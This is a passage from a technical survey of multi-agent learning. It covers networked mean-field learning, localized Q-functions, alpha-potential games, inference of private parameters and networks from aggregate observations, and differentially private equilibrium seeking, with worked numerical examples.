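Benjamin and Abate study how a finite population could learn a mean-field equilibrium while the system is running, without a simulator or restarts. They compare central learning, where one agent updates its policy and everyone copies it, independent learning, where each agent learns alone, and networked learning, where agents also exchange policies with their neighbours.

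Agents find it harder to estimate their Q-functions when the population has many different policies. In theory, exchanging policies reduces this variety, so Benjamin and Abate's guarantee for networked agents lies between those for central and independent learning. If the two agents farthest apart in the network are d links apart, then C rounds of exchange, with C less than d, leave roughly a fraction (1 − 1/d)^C of the difference between the central and independent guarantees. After d rounds, no difference remains, because one policy has had time to reach everyone. With d = 10, five rounds remove about 40% of the difference.

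These guarantees assume that the equilibrium is unique, and they require such slow learning that none of the three methods made progress in a practical time. Benjamin and Abate therefore let agents store their experience and learn from it repeatedly, which the theory does not cover. They also replaced the arbitrary exchange of policies with one based on reward. Each agent tries out its new policy for a while, then sends it to its neighbours with the reward it received, and agents are more likely to adopt policies with higher rewards.

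In the experiments, agents moved around a grid and earned rewards for gathering together or for meeting at one of several targets. With a single round of exchange per update, networked agents clearly outperformed independent ones and often matched those with a central learner. The follow-up, *Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation* (Benjamin and Abate, 2024), used neural networks instead of tables and enlarged the grid from at most 16 by 16 cells to 100 by 100. There, networked agents earned significantly more than both independent agents and those with a central learner.

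The networked agents had an advantage over central learning because they tested many updates and spread the better ones, whereas under central learning everyone adopted the updates of one arbitrary agent, good or bad. Benjamin and Abate prove that this selection raises expected rewards faster if the tests rank policies correctly and everyone ends up with the same policy. A central learner that tested every agent's update and distributed the best one should gain the same advantage, so the result does not show that decentralisation itself improves learning.

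These were also mostly coordination games, in which an agent benefits when others adopt its good policy. Competing firms have less reason to share their policies, though Benjamin and Abate report that communication also raised rewards in a game without this feature.

The experiments show another problem with measuring success by how little an agent could gain from deviating. Independent agents sometimes scored as well as networked ones on this measure, or slightly better, while earning far less. They had hardly learned to gather, and one agent can gain little by changing its own behaviour when the others have not gathered.

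### What does the population signal add?

An aggregate can be a large signal. On the 100-by-100 grid, the distribution of agents consists of 10,000 numbers. Benjamin and Abate let agents estimate this distribution by counting the others they can see and combining their counts with their neighbours' counts. Agents that nobody has counted are assumed to be spread evenly over the grid.

Suppose there are 100 agents and ten cells, and an agent has counted 20 others in cell A and 20 in cell B. It spreads the remaining 60 evenly across all ten cells, which adds 6 percentage points to each cell's share, and estimates that 26% of the population is in cell A. If it knows that its counts for A and B are complete, it can improve its estimate by spreading the remaining 60 across only the other eight cells. It then estimates 20% for A and 7.5% for each unseen cell.

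*Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* (2025) later tested how much such estimates matter for agents that try to maximise the population's average reward. Replacing networked agents' estimates with the true distribution did not appear to change their performance, apart from more variation in one game. It did not help independent agents either. Policies that ignored the distribution did about as well in most cases. In these tasks, exchanging policies seems to have mattered much more than knowing the aggregate accurately. This may not hold in a market with sudden changes in demand, where the best action depends on what the others are doing now.

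### Ignoring distant agents

Mean-field games treat all agents as interchangeable, but on a road network a traffic light affects the next junction more than it affects one across town. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) uses this difference to simplify the Q-function. In its model, an agent's next state depends on its own current state and action and on its neighbours' current states, while its reward depends on its own state and action. Each agent follows a localized policy, which uses only the agent's own state.

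A full Q-function covers the states and actions of the whole network. If each of 100 agents has two states and two actions, it has 4^100, or about 10^60, entries. Qu and colleagues keep only the states and actions of agents within κ links of agent i.

The error is small because influence takes time to travel. An agent κ + 1 links away cannot affect agent i's state until κ + 1 rounds have passed, and by then rewards count only γ^(κ+1) as much. If rewards lie between 0 and r̄, everything a more distant agent can change is worth at most

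r̄·γ^(κ+1) + r̄·γ^(κ+2) + … = r̄·γ^(κ+1)/(1 − γ)

The largest possible value of the Q-function is r̄/(1 − γ), so the error is at most a fraction γ^(κ+1) of it.

| Discount factor γ | Bound for κ = 5 | Bound for κ = 10 | κ needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12% | 2% | 12 |
| 0.9 | 53% | 31% | 43 |
| 0.99 | 94% | 90% | 458 |

The size of the table no longer depends on the size of the population, but it can still be enormous. On a line, with two states and two actions per agent, the table needs about four million entries for κ = 5 and about 10^15 for κ = 12. If an agent cares about the distant future, discounting alone does little to keep the table small.

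The guarantee improves if the effect of the past on agents' states fades quickly. Suppose the probabilities of an agent's current state and action get at least twice as close to their long-run values every round. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 2, the bound by Qu and colleagues then falls from about 97 times the largest single-round reward to about half that reward. The table for κ = 2 on a line has only 1,024 entries.

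The algorithm alternates between estimating these shortened Q-functions and adjusting the policies. During training, each agent exchanges information with all agents within κ links. After training, it acts on its own state without exchanging messages. If κ is zero, agents do not communicate during training either, and each learns as if it were alone.

The agents in this model maximise the average reward of the whole network, so the result is not a Nash equilibrium. Each agent adjusts its policy using the Q-functions of all agents within κ links because its actions affect their rewards. The algorithm approaches a point where small changes to the policies would hardly improve the average, but a very different combination of policies may be much better.

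The bound on the shortened Q-function does not depend on this shared goal, so a self-interested agent could use the function to value its own actions while the others keep their policies fixed. Convergence to an equilibrium when several such agents learn at once is a separate question, as it was for gradient play. Recent work, including *Causality Meets Locality* (2025), still builds on the shortened Q-function. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) notes that influence also decays when policies use the neighbours' states. This covers policies that respond to a sensed aggregate of those states.

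### When distant agents still matter

Discounting guarantees the decay, so the argument fails for agents that care about their long-run average reward. Suppose agents are arranged in a line, agent 1 never changes its state, and every other agent copies the agent to its left. Agent 1's state eventually spreads to everyone, however long the line is. It takes 99 rounds to reach agent 100, so it has little effect on that agent's discounted reward, but the delay makes no difference to its long-run average.

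Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward*, show that the average-reward problem can include problems known to be hard, such as colouring a graph so that no two linked points have the same colour, so no general decay result can hold. They prove that influence decays exponentially if the interactions are weak enough. Let C_ij be the largest change in the probabilities of agent i's next state that a change in agent j's current state can cause. C_ii also includes the effect of agent i's own action. The interactions are weak enough if, for every agent i, the sum of C_ij over all j stays below 1 by a fixed margin.

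In an epidemic, suppose an infected person recovers with probability 0.5 each round and each infected neighbour passes on the disease with probability at most 0.1. The person's own state can change the probabilities of their next state by 0.5, and each neighbour's state can change them by 0.1. The condition holds if nobody has more than four neighbours. Like the infinity-norm test for gradient play, it limits the total influence on any one agent, so one well-connected person is enough to violate it.

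Violating the condition does not mean that decay fails. Qu and colleagues report that in randomly generated examples, influence decayed exponentially with high probability.

### Equilibria when each player sees only its own state

*Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (Plank and Zhang, 2026) returns to agents with different goals. In one version of the game, each player moves along a line, subject to random shocks. Its penalty grows with its speed, its distance from certain other players, and its distance from its own target at the end. The weight ω_ij determines how much distance from player j adds to player i's penalty.

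Each player's policy uses only the time and its own position. Since the shocks are independent, the players' positions are independent too, and the expected squared distance between players i and j is

(m_i − m_j)² + v_i + v_j

where m is a player's mean position and v its variance. Player i cannot change m_j or v_j. To improve its policy, it therefore needs to know only the weighted sum Σ_j ω_ij·m_j at each moment, besides its own parameters. This sum is a local aggregate of planned positions instead of current ones. If a player does not know the parameters, Plank and Zhang note that it can estimate its gradient from records of its own positions and costs.

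The policy combines a planned speed for each moment with a correction that depends on how far shocks have pushed the player from its mean position. Each player repeatedly adjusts both parts by gradient steps on its own cost. If ω_ij = ω_ji for every pair, the policies converge to a Nash equilibrium, and their distance to it shrinks by a constant factor per round. This is an equilibrium only among policies that use the player's own position and no one else's. A player that could also see where shocks had pushed the others might lower its cost by following them.

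Plank and Zhang conclude that total computation grows only in proportion to the number of players, N. This holds if the number of rounds stays the same, but the safe step size for the planned speeds depends on the network. If every player gives every other player a weight of 1, the largest eigenvalue in their formula equals N, so the step size must shrink and the guaranteed number of rounds grows in proportion to N. Weights of 1/N would avoid this.

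### Almost having a potential

The result for symmetric weights relies on a potential function. For other weights, Plank and Zhang use an α-potential, a function whose change matches the change in a player's cost to within α whenever that player alone changes its policy. At the function's minimum, no player can reduce its own cost by more than α by changing its policy alone, so the minimum is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = α.

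Two agents with strategies between 0 and 2 show how this works. Let their costs be

J_1 = ½s_1² − s_1(1 + 0.25·s_2) and J_2 = ½s_2² − s_2(1 + 0.15·s_1)

Agent 1 responds more strongly to agent 2 than the reverse, so no exact potential exists. Averaging the two couplings gives

Φ = ½s_1² + ½s_2² − s_1 − s_2 − 0.2·s_1s_2

When either agent changes its strategy, the resulting changes in its cost and in Φ differ by at most 0.05·2·2 = 0.2, so α is 0.2. The minimum of Φ is at (1.25, 1.25), where either agent could lower its cost by only about 0.002 by deviating. The guaranteed bound of 0.2 is about a hundred times larger because α allows for the worst deviation anywhere in the game.

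In Plank and Zhang's game, α is proportional to C_Q, the largest total difference between the weights a player gives to others and the weights they give to it. They prove that gradient learning, with a limit on the size of the plans, comes within an error of order N·C_Q² of an equilibrium. For example, if the two weights in every pair differ by 1/N², the error is of order 1/N. Unlike mean-field approximations, this result doesn't require the weights to vanish in large populations, only the differences between them.

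The simulations went better than the theorem suggests. Ten players started at mean positions from 5 down to −4 and had targets from −4 up to 5, so most had to cross paths. On random one-way networks, where each possible link existed with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, the policies approached the exact equilibrium about as closely as on symmetric networks, until noise from the simulated shocks hid further progress.

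The structure of the costs partly explains this. A player's corrections for shocks affect its own variance but not the mean positions of others, so each player can learn them as if it were alone. Asymmetric weights matter only for the planned speeds. The stacked gradient for the planned speeds is strongly monotone under a condition that Plank and Zhang use elsewhere to prove that an equilibrium exists, and it remains strongly monotone if the condition fails slightly. Small gradient steps then lead to the exact equilibrium without the need for a potential function.

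The simulations used ten players, so they provide little evidence about large populations. Their gradients came from a simulation of the whole game, so they did not test whether players could learn from their own records alone.

### Can the players find a better potential themselves?

Chen and Maheshwari (2026), in *Distributed Learning of α-Potential Functions in Strategic Multi-agent Systems*, try to find the smallest possible α when each player knows only its own payoff function. They first choose a family of candidate potentials, such as all quadratic functions of the players' actions. A coordinator then proposes a list of deviations to test how well a candidate matches the players' payoffs. Each player calculates its largest mismatch on this list and exchanges candidate parameters with its neighbours until the players agree on a function that keeps everyone's mismatch small. The coordinator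 uses the result to look for a more demanding list.

They tested two ways to search for lists. One systematically divides up the possible deviations and comes with a guarantee, but is too slow for large games. The other tries small random changes, which is faster but has no guarantee. For comparison, they used the simple construction from the two-agent example above, which averages the two couplings in each pair.

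| Game | Search method | α from averaging couplings | Best α found | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 players | Systematic | 0.448 | 0.369 | 17.6% |
| 50 players | Random changes | 33.5 | 31.8 | 5.2% |

The improvement for 50 players is modest, and only four of the nine settings tested produced any. An α of 31.8 is also large in this game, since switching from one extreme action to the other changes a player's payoff by at most about 100. Chen and Maheshwari could select the best result because these games have an exact formula for α, which is not available in general.

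The method needs a lot of computation even when payoff functions stay local. A quadratic potential has 1,325 parameters for 50 players and about 50 million for 10,000, because the number grows with the square of the population. In the 50-player test, each setting used 200 search steps with two trials each, and every trial took 10,000 rounds of messages. Each player therefore sent more than five billion numbers per setting to each of its two neighbours, not counting any final checks. On sparse networks, limiting the potential to pairs of players who affect each other would reduce the number of parameters. About 30,000 would be enough for 10,000 players on a line.

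## What can an agent infer about others from its aggregate?

An agent can follow gradient play without knowing anyone else's strategy, cost function or links, but it might still be able to infer some of this information. For example, a seller that sets its price from yesterday's sales can also keep the sales records and analyse them.

A neighbour sees its own strategy and local aggregate in every round, and colluding neighbours can pool this information. An eavesdropper intercepts messages, but agents that only sense their aggregates send none, so an outsider would need its own sensor. An observer may want to infer strategies, such as a household's electricity use, cost parameters, such as a firm's production costs, or the links that show who influences whom.

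### What agent 1 can work out

Let each agent in the three-agent example have a private parameter θ_i in place of the 1:

J_i = ½s_i² − s_i(θ_i + 0.25·z_i)

Here θ_i is the strategy agent i would choose alone. Agent 1's only neighbour is agent 2, and the link has weight 1, so agent 1's local aggregate equals agent 2's strategy. If agent 1 senses its aggregate accurately, it learns this strategy without any analysis, whatever the learning rule.

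Suppose agent 1 also knows the network, the weights and that everyone uses gradient play with τ = 0.5. Write s_i(k) for agent i's strategy after k rounds. Agent 2's update is

s_2(k+1) = 0.5·s_2(k) + 0.5·θ_2 + 0.125·(s_1(k) + s_3(k))

Agent 1 knows everything here except θ_2 and s_3(k). It can double both sides and move the known terms to the left:

m(k) = 2·s_2(k+1) − s_2(k) − 0.25·s_1(k) = θ_2 + 0.25·s_3(k)

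So m(k) is a number agent 1 can compute, but it mixes agent 2's parameter with agent 3's strategy. To go further, agent 1 uses what it knows about how agent 3 moves. Let d(k) = s_3(k) − θ_3. Agent 3's update then becomes d(k+1) = 0.5·d(k) + 0.125·s_2(k), which gives

m(0) = (θ_2 + 0.25·θ_3) + 0.25·d(0)

m(1) = (θ_2 + 0.25·θ_3) + 0.125·d(0) + 0.03125·s_2(0)

These two equations have two unknowns, θ_2 + 0.25·θ_3 and d(0), where d(0) is agent 3's starting strategy minus θ_3. Agent 1 needs only three readings of its aggregate to solve them. If every θ_i is 1 and everyone starts at 0, as in the rounds worked out earlier, the readings are 0, 0.5 and 0.875. Agent 1 computes m(0) = 1 and m(1) = 1.125, and concludes that d(0) = −1 and θ_2 + 0.25·θ_3 = 1.25.

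Agent 1 cannot find θ_2 and θ_3 separately, however long it watches. Suppose θ_3 and agent 3's starting strategy were both higher by 1. Agent 3's strategy would then be higher by 1 in every round, and agent 2 would aim 0.25 higher. If θ_2 were also lower by 0.25, the two changes would cancel and agent 1 would sense the same aggregate.

| θ_2 | θ_3 | Agent 3 starts at | What agent 1 senses |
|---|---|---|---|
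| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.875, 1.141, … |
| 0.75 | 2 | 1 | 0, 0.5, 0.875, 1.141, … |
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 0, 0.5, 0.875, 1.141, … |

Agent 1 could try varying its own strategy to see how agent 2 responds, but agent 2 would respond identically in all three cases.

If agent 1 also knows that agent 3 started at zero, only the first row is possible. Then d(0) = −θ_3, so θ_3 = 1 and θ_2 = 1.25 − 0.25 = 1. In this example, the convention of starting every agent at zero lets agent 1 recover both private parameters, including that of an agent it never observes.

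The fourth reading lets agent 1 check its assumptions, though it adds no information about the parameters. If agent 2 were using a different step size, the prediction of 1.141 would usually be wrong. An agent that did not know about agent 3 could also discover that something else was influencing agent 2, because m(k) would otherwise stay constant, whereas in the example it rises from 1 to 1.125 and then 1.203.

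### Degree, time and side knowledge

Agent 2 has two neighbours and learns less about each of them. It senses s_1 + s_3, from which it can compute θ_1 + θ_3. Because agents 1 and 3 respond to it in exactly the same way, it can never determine θ_1 and θ_3 separately, even if it knows that both agents started at zero.

More neighbours do not always give this protection. If agent 3 used a step size of 0.25 while agent 1 kept 0.5, their strategies would approach their targets at different speeds. If agent 2 knew both step sizes and knew that both agents started at zero, it could then recover θ_1 and θ_3 from the next two sums. Collusion also removes the protection. If agent 1 tells agent 2 its strategies, agent 2 can subtract them from its aggregate and find θ_3 from two successive values of s_3, wherever agent 3 started.

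Observing for longer usually helps an agent, but only if it started early enough. At equilibrium, agent 1 can compute θ_2 + 0.25·θ_3 from a single reading, as (15/16)·s_2 − 0.25·s_1, without knowing the step size. But the effect of agent 3's starting point on m(k) halves every round. After ten rounds it is about 0.0002·d(0), and an agent that started observing then would gain little from knowing that agent 3 started at zero.

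The reconstruction is also sensitive to errors. If agent 1's second reading is wrong by 0.01, its estimate of θ_3 is wrong by 0.24. The problem is much worse for more distant agents. On a line of ten agents that all start at zero, agent 1 could in principle recover all nine other parameters after nine rounds. But a one-unit change in agent 10's parameter initially changes agent 2's strategy by only about 0.00000003, which a real sensor would be unlikely to detect.

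An observer may also be able to use approximate values. If agent 1 knows from another source that θ_3 lies between 0.9 and 1.1, it can narrow θ_2 to between 0.975 and 1.025.

### Messages can reveal more than a sensed sum

Agents that estimate their aggregate from messages give observers more information. *On Privatizing Equilibrium Computation in Aggregate Games over Networks* (Gade, Winnicki and Bose, 2019) studies an observer who follows the learning method's rules but records everything it receives. The paper applies this model to the consensus method of *Distributed Algorithms for Aggregative Games on Graphs*, in which an agent's next message is the average it has computed plus the change in its strategy.

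An observer who sees every message into and out of an agent, and knows the averaging weights, can repeat the averaging step. Subtracting the result from the agent's next message gives the exact change in the agent's strategy. The agent's first message is its starting strategy, so adding the changes to it gives the agent's strategy in every round.

In the earlier example of three Cournot firms, firm 1 exchanges messages only with firm 2, so firm 2 sees everything that firm 1 sends and receives. Firm 2 also knows that the step size is 0.1 and that the market price is 100 minus total output.

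| What firm 2 finds out about firm 1 | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 12 | 14.4 |
| Average after messages | 14 | 17.4 |
| Next message | 16.4 | 18.3 |
| Change in output | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Gradient | −24 | −9 |
| Marginal cost | 22 | 24.4 |

To get the gradient, firm 2 divides the change in output by the step size and reverses the sign. It then removes the part of the gradient that comes from the market, which it can calculate, leaving firm 1's cost of producing one more unit. If firm 2 knows that costs are quadratic, the two values in the last row give it firm 1's production cost, 10q + ½q², apart from any fixed cost. This calculation fails if firm 1 has reached a limit on its output, because projection then hides part of the gradient.

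Firm 1 receives no messages from firm 3, but it can work them out if it also sees the market price. At a price of 40, total output is 60. The firms' estimates always sum to total output, so firm 3's first estimate must be 60 − 12 − 18 = 30. Gade and colleagues use the same step in an example with five firms, where an observer who controls one firm and sees the true aggregate recovers the cost functions of all the others.

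If the firms had sensed total output directly, firm 1 would have known only its rivals' combined output. From two totals it could have worked out the sum of their cost parameters, but not each rival's parameter. Firms can limit what their messages reveal by encrypting them or by adding noise, as *Privacy Guarantee for Nash Equilibrium Computation of Aggregative Games* (2025) does.

### What counts as hidden?

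Shakarami, De Persis and Monshizadeh (2019), in *Privacy and Robustness Guarantees in Distributed Dynamics for Aggregative Games*, designed a message-based method that hides certain information without noise or encryption. Their aggregate is a weighted average, (1/N)·Σ_j h_j s_j, where h_j is a positive weight that only agent j knows. Each agent sends its neighbours an estimate σ_i of this average and an auxiliary number ψ_i that helps the estimates to agree. It never sends its strategy. The method runs in continuous time:

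rate of change of s_i = −k_i · (agent i's gradient, evaluated at σ_i)

rate of change of σ_i = −σ_i + h_i s_i − Σ_j (ψ_i − ψ_j)

rate of change of ψ_i = Σ_j (σ_i − σ_j)

The sums run over the agents that exchange messages with agent i, and k_i is a private speed of adjustment.

Shakarami and colleagues call the method private if an observer cannot uniquely determine an agent's strategy. To prove that it is private, they construct a second version of the system that has different strategies and parameters but produces exactly the same messages. The observer may know the algorithm and the message network and see every message. The guarantee also holds if all other N − 1 agents collude. It assumes quadratic costs and unconstrained strategies, and it depends on h_i and k_i staying secret.

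The guarantee hides only the scale of an agent's strategy, because an observer can rearrange the second equation to calculate h_i s_i at every moment. If the product is 10, the agent may be playing 10 with a weight of 1 or 5 with a weight of 2. But if the product doubles, the observer knows that the strategy has doubled, and if it is zero, the strategy must be zero. An observer who learned the agent's strategy at any one moment, perhaps from an old electricity bill, could calculate h_i and then the agent's strategy at every other moment. The private speed hides the scale of the cost parameters in a similar way, because a fast agent with mild costs can send the same messages as a slow agent with steep ones.

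In many games, all strategies count equally, so there are no private weights. For these games, Shakarami and colleagues suggest that each agent choose a secret number p_i and work with a rescaled strategy ŝ_i, where s_i = p_i ŝ_i. This protects only ŝ_i, although they say it preserves privacy. An observer can still calculate the strategy the agent actually plays, p_i ŝ_i, from the messages, because it replaces h_i s_i in the modified equations.

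Gade and colleagues use a different definition, based on whether an observer with a complete list of the other agents' cost functions could tell which belonged to whom. Agent 1 in the three-agent example can do this. If it knows that θ_2 and θ_3 are 1 and 2 in some order, then θ_2 + 0.25·θ_3 is either 1.5 or 2.25, and it can tell which from its readings. Agent 2 cannot, because it learns only θ_1 + θ_3, which is the same in either order. So agent 1's inability to reconstruct the parameters from its readings alone gives the other agents little protection once agent 1 has a short list of possibilities.

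### Can an observer recover the network?

The observers discussed so far know who affects whom. Researchers have also tried to recover the network itself from the strategies that agents play, but they generally assume that the observer sees every agent's strategy, which is far more information than a local aggregate.

One equilibrium is not enough to identify the links and preferences that produced it. The profile (10/7, 12/7, 10/7) in the running example fits a line of agents who would each choose 1 on their own. It fits equally well with unlinked agents who would choose those three numbers on their own. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) gives the extreme case in which all payoffs are zero and every profile is an equilibrium, and therefore tries to estimate the whole set of payoffs that fit the observed play. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025)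 gives an algorithm that finds parameters under which an observed profile is an equilibrium, but other parameters may fit too. More varied data narrow the possibilities. In *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (2026), the observer sees many profiles, each under known external conditions, and looks for parameters that make all of them approximate equilibria.

Leng, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Quadratic Games on Networks*, consider agents who play many linear quadratic games on the same network. The agents' stand-alone preferences, θ_i in the notation above, change from game to game. An observer who sees only the equilibrium strategies estimates the links and preferences together.

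With 20 agents and 50 games, the observer has 1,000 strategies from which to estimate 1,000 preferences and the weights of 190 possible links. Unknowns would still outnumber observations with more games, because each game adds 20 strategies and 20 unknown preferences. The method therefore has to assume something about how preferences vary. If they vary independently between agents, correlations between strategies must come from the network. In the three-agent example, the strategies of agents 1 and 2 would have a correlation of 0.48. Agents 1 and 3 share no link, but their strategies would still have a correlation of 0.19 because both agents respond to agent 2. The method therefore has to separate direct from indirect effects. A second version assumes instead that linked agents have similar preferences.

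In simulations with 20 agents, the method's estimates explained over 90% of the variation in agents' preferences. It found links more accurately when agents affected one another strongly, and less accurately in dense networks, where the effects of different neighbours are harder to separate. Its results generally improved with more games.

Inferring links from real data was much harder. The table gives the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen linked pair above a randomly chosen unlinked pair, so guessing would score 0.5. The range covers the two versions of the method.

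| Data | Network used as the truth | Simple correlation | Leng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 choices about housing and facilities by 182 Indian households | Self-reported friendships | 0.525 | 0.575–0.576 |
| Imports and exports of 96 products each by 235 countries | Trade between countries six years earlier | 0.523 | 0.622–0.677 |

An observer with a score of 0.576 could not confidently tell whether two particular households were friends. These scores also come from the settings that worked best, which an observer could not have identified without already knowing the network. But friendship may be a poor guide to who influences whose housing choices, so a low score does not prove that the method found the wrong influences. Leng and colleagues give no guarantee that the method recovers the true network. It also requires the observer to know the form of the payoffs, which *Learning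 to Infer Structures of Network Games* (2022) does not.

Garg and Jaakkola (2017), in *Local Aggregative Games*, study network games with yes-or-no choices. They look for a directed network with few links in which each observed set of votes is close to an equilibrium. The network they recovered from the US Supreme Court's non-unanimous rulings of 2013 separated the conservative justices from the liberal ones, with Anthony Kennedy between them. The network from US Senate votes had few links between the parties.

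These results are plausible, but they can't be checked because nobody knows the true networks. The method could draw links between justices who vote alike because they share a legal philosophy, even if they never influenced one another. Garg and Jaakkola also prove that approximating a network can require exponentially many queries if the observer can learn only the loss of each candidate network it proposes. They argue that data on several equilibria could avoid this problem by ruling out many candidates at once.

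### Pushing the agents to learn more

An observer can get more information from watching agents learn than from seeing only their final equilibrium, but the strategies soon settle and later rounds add almost nothing. Xin, Zhang and colleagues let the observer disturb some of the agents in *Revealing Strategic Interactions in Network Games Under Decaying Active Probing* (2026). For example, an electricity company could offer temporary rebates to a few households and watch how the changes in consumption spread.

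Which agent is disturbed affects what an observer can learn. If agents 1 and 3 in the three-agent example have the same preferences and start at the same strategy, disturbing agent 2 keeps them moving together, so the observer cannot separate their effects on agent 2. Disturbing agent 1 moves them apart, so it is the better choice here, even though agent 2 is the most central.

Xin and colleagues prove that the observer can recover every link weight exactly after a finite number of rounds by applying random disturbances that slowly fade. This requires linear quadratic payoffs, best-response play that would converge without the disturbances, and disturbances that reach the whole network in a sufficiently varied way. The observer must also see all strategies and know the disturbances it applies. If agents' choices also contain random errors, the observer can no longer recover the exact weights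 in finite time, but its estimates still converge to them, and after some finite time it identifies exactly which links exist.

The agents still converge to their equilibrium, but the disturbances must fade very slowly to remain informative. With three agents and the fastest fading the theorem allows, reducing the bound on the distance to equilibrium tenfold takes over 100 million times as many rounds. An observer could avoid most of this delay by stopping the disturbances once it has recovered the network. With exact data, it can tell that it has done so when only one set of weights fits its observations.

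## How can private data be protected, and at what cost?

Agents that exchange messages can protect private data by adding noise to the messages, sending fewer and coarser ones, or encrypting them. Most researchers who study the first two options measure protection by differential privacy, a concept from database research.

Differential privacy compares neighbouring games, which are identical except for one agent's cost function. The observer sees every message. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially private Nash equilibrium seeking for networked aggregative games*, assume that it also knows the starting strategies, the averaging weights, the step sizes, the noise distributions and all the other cost functions. A learning method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring games and any set O of possible message sequences,

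P(messages in O in one game) ≤ e^ε · P(messages in O in the other) + δ

When δ is zero, no sequence of messages is more than e^ε times as likely under one cost function as under the other. An observer who starts with even odds can reach odds of at most e^ε to 1, which is 1.1 to 1 for ε = 0.1 and 148 to 1 for ε = 5. A positive δ allows this bound to fail. An agent that published its cost function with probability δ and otherwise sent nothing would satisfy (0, δ)-differential privacy, so δ = 1 guarantees no privacy.

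### One noisy message

In the earlier example of three Cournot firms, firm 1 has production cost 10q + ½q², and its second message is 16.4. If its cost were 20q + ½q², its gradient in the first round would be −14 instead of −24, and its second message would be 15.4. Firm 1 can make these two cases harder to tell apart by adding a random number w to its message. It draws w from a Laplace distribution with scale b, which has density e^(−|w|/b)/(2b).

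Suppose b is 2 and the observer receives 17. The noise was then 0.6 if the cost is 10q + ½q² and 1.6 if it is 20q + ½q². The noise density is e^((1.6 − 0.6)/2) = e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as high in the first case as in the second. No received value can give a larger ratio in favour of either cost function, because the two possible messages differ by 1 before noise is added. For these two cost functions, the message therefore has ε = 0.5, and an observer who initially gave each a 50% chance can become at most 62% sure of either one.

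### Why privacy and convergence conflict

Privacy losses add up over messages. If firm 1 sent ten messages that each differed by 1 between the two cost functions, the total ε would be 5. To keep the total at 0.5, the firm would have to add ten times as much noise to every message.

But steady noise ruins the firms' estimates, because errors in the sum of those estimates accumulate. The mean square of Laplace noise is 2b², so if three firms used b = 2 for 100 rounds, their estimated total would typically be off by √(3·100·8) ≈ 49, compared with a true total of 54 at equilibrium.

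### Noise that fades along with the steps

Ye and colleagues let both the noise and the steps shrink. In round k, the step size is c·q^k and the noise scale is d·q̄^k, with q < q̄ < 1. A different cost function changes an agent's next message only through its gradient step. If no gradient exceeds C in size, the change is at most 2C·c·q^k. Dividing by the noise scale and adding over all rounds gives a geometric series with the total

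ε = 2cC·q̄ / (d(q̄ − q))

This total covers infinitely many rounds, and it stays the same if the message network changes over time.

Protecting privacy reduces accuracy. The agents' step sizes add up to c/(1 − q), so each agent can move at most C·c/(1 − q) before it effectively stops, even if it has not reached the equilibrium. The bound on the final squared distance to equilibrium includes a fraction e^(−μc/(1−q)) of the initial squared distance. Its other terms depend on the step sizes, and the noise term grows as 1/ε. The method of Ye and colleagues can achieve any chosen ε, or any chosen accuracy if privacy does not matter, but not both together.

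They tested the method on five electricity users with the cost

(s_i − ŝ_i)² + (0.04·Q + 5)·s_i

where Q is total consumption and ŝ_i, the user's ideal consumption, ranges from 50 to 70. With c = 1, q = 0.9, d = 1 and q̄ = 0.99, consumption settled close to the equilibrium. The formula then gives ε = 22C, and even C = 1 would allow odds of 3.6 billion to 1.

The formula covers the worst possible pair of cost functions, but a modest difference between cost functions is also poorly hidden. Suppose the observer wants to know whether user 1's ideal consumption is 50 or 51. Tracing the updates for both values gives a total ε of about 12, and the odds in favour of the right answer would typically reach several hundred to one. Cutting this ε to 1 takes twelve times as much noise, which makes the resulting errors twelve times as large.

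The accuracy theorem also has conflicting conditions. It requires the stacked gradient to be strongly monotone over unbounded strategies, but such a gradient grows without limit, so no bound C can exist. Bounding the strategies may not be enough, because Laplace noise can push an agent's estimate of the aggregate to any value, as Wang and Nedić (2024) point out in *Differentially-private Distributed Algorithms for Aggregative Games with Guaranteed Convergence*. In Cournot competition with a linear price, the gradient then has no bound.

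### Weaker coupling between agents

Wang and Nedić keep the noise and gradually reduce how much agents listen to one another. Agent i updates its estimate v_i of the average by

v_i ← v_i + γ_k · Σ_j L_ij · [(v_j + ζ_j) − (v_i + ζ_i)] + (new s_i − old s_i)

where ζ_i is its noise, L_ij = L_ji is the weight on its exchange with agent j, and γ_k shrinks to zero. Agent i uses the same noisy value for itself that it sends to others. Each exchange therefore adds to one estimate exactly what it takes from another, and the estimates keep summing to the true total.

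With suitable schedules, strategies converge to the exact equilibrium with probability 1 if the game is strictly monotone, the allowed sets are closed, bounded and convex, and the gradients are Lipschitz. The noise scale b_k can grow because the noise is multiplied by γ_k before it enters the estimates. Wang and Nedić state that the total ε over infinitely many rounds is finite if the sum of τ_k/b_k is finite.

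Protecting private data slows convergence. The table is for a strongly monotone game with steps of 1/k, a μ that is not too small, and the slowest weakening that the convergence theorem allows.

| Noise scale grows as | Total privacy loss, if the first round counts as 1 | Bound on squared distance falls almost as fast as | Rounds needed to cut that bound tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| k^0.05 | 20.6 | 1/k^0.45 | 170 times as many |
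| k^0.2 | 5.6 | 1/k^0.3 | 2,200 times as many |
| k^0.4 | 3.1 | 1/k^0.1 | 10 billion times as many |

Wang and Nedić simulated 20 firms with noise that grew as k^0.2. They weakened the coupling as 1/k^0.9, which is faster than necessary, so their bound falls only as 1/k^0.1.

### What exact convergence gives away

An observer who sees all the messages can undo much of this protection. The exchanged terms in the update are public, so the observer can calculate v_i − s_i exactly in every round. Subtracting this difference from agent i's message leaves s_i + ζ_i, a noisy reading of the agent's strategy. Once strategies have settled, the observer can average these readings. With the noise from the simulation, an observer who averaged 10,000 readings could estimate a firm's output to within about 0.02, in markets where each firm's capacity is between 8 and 10.

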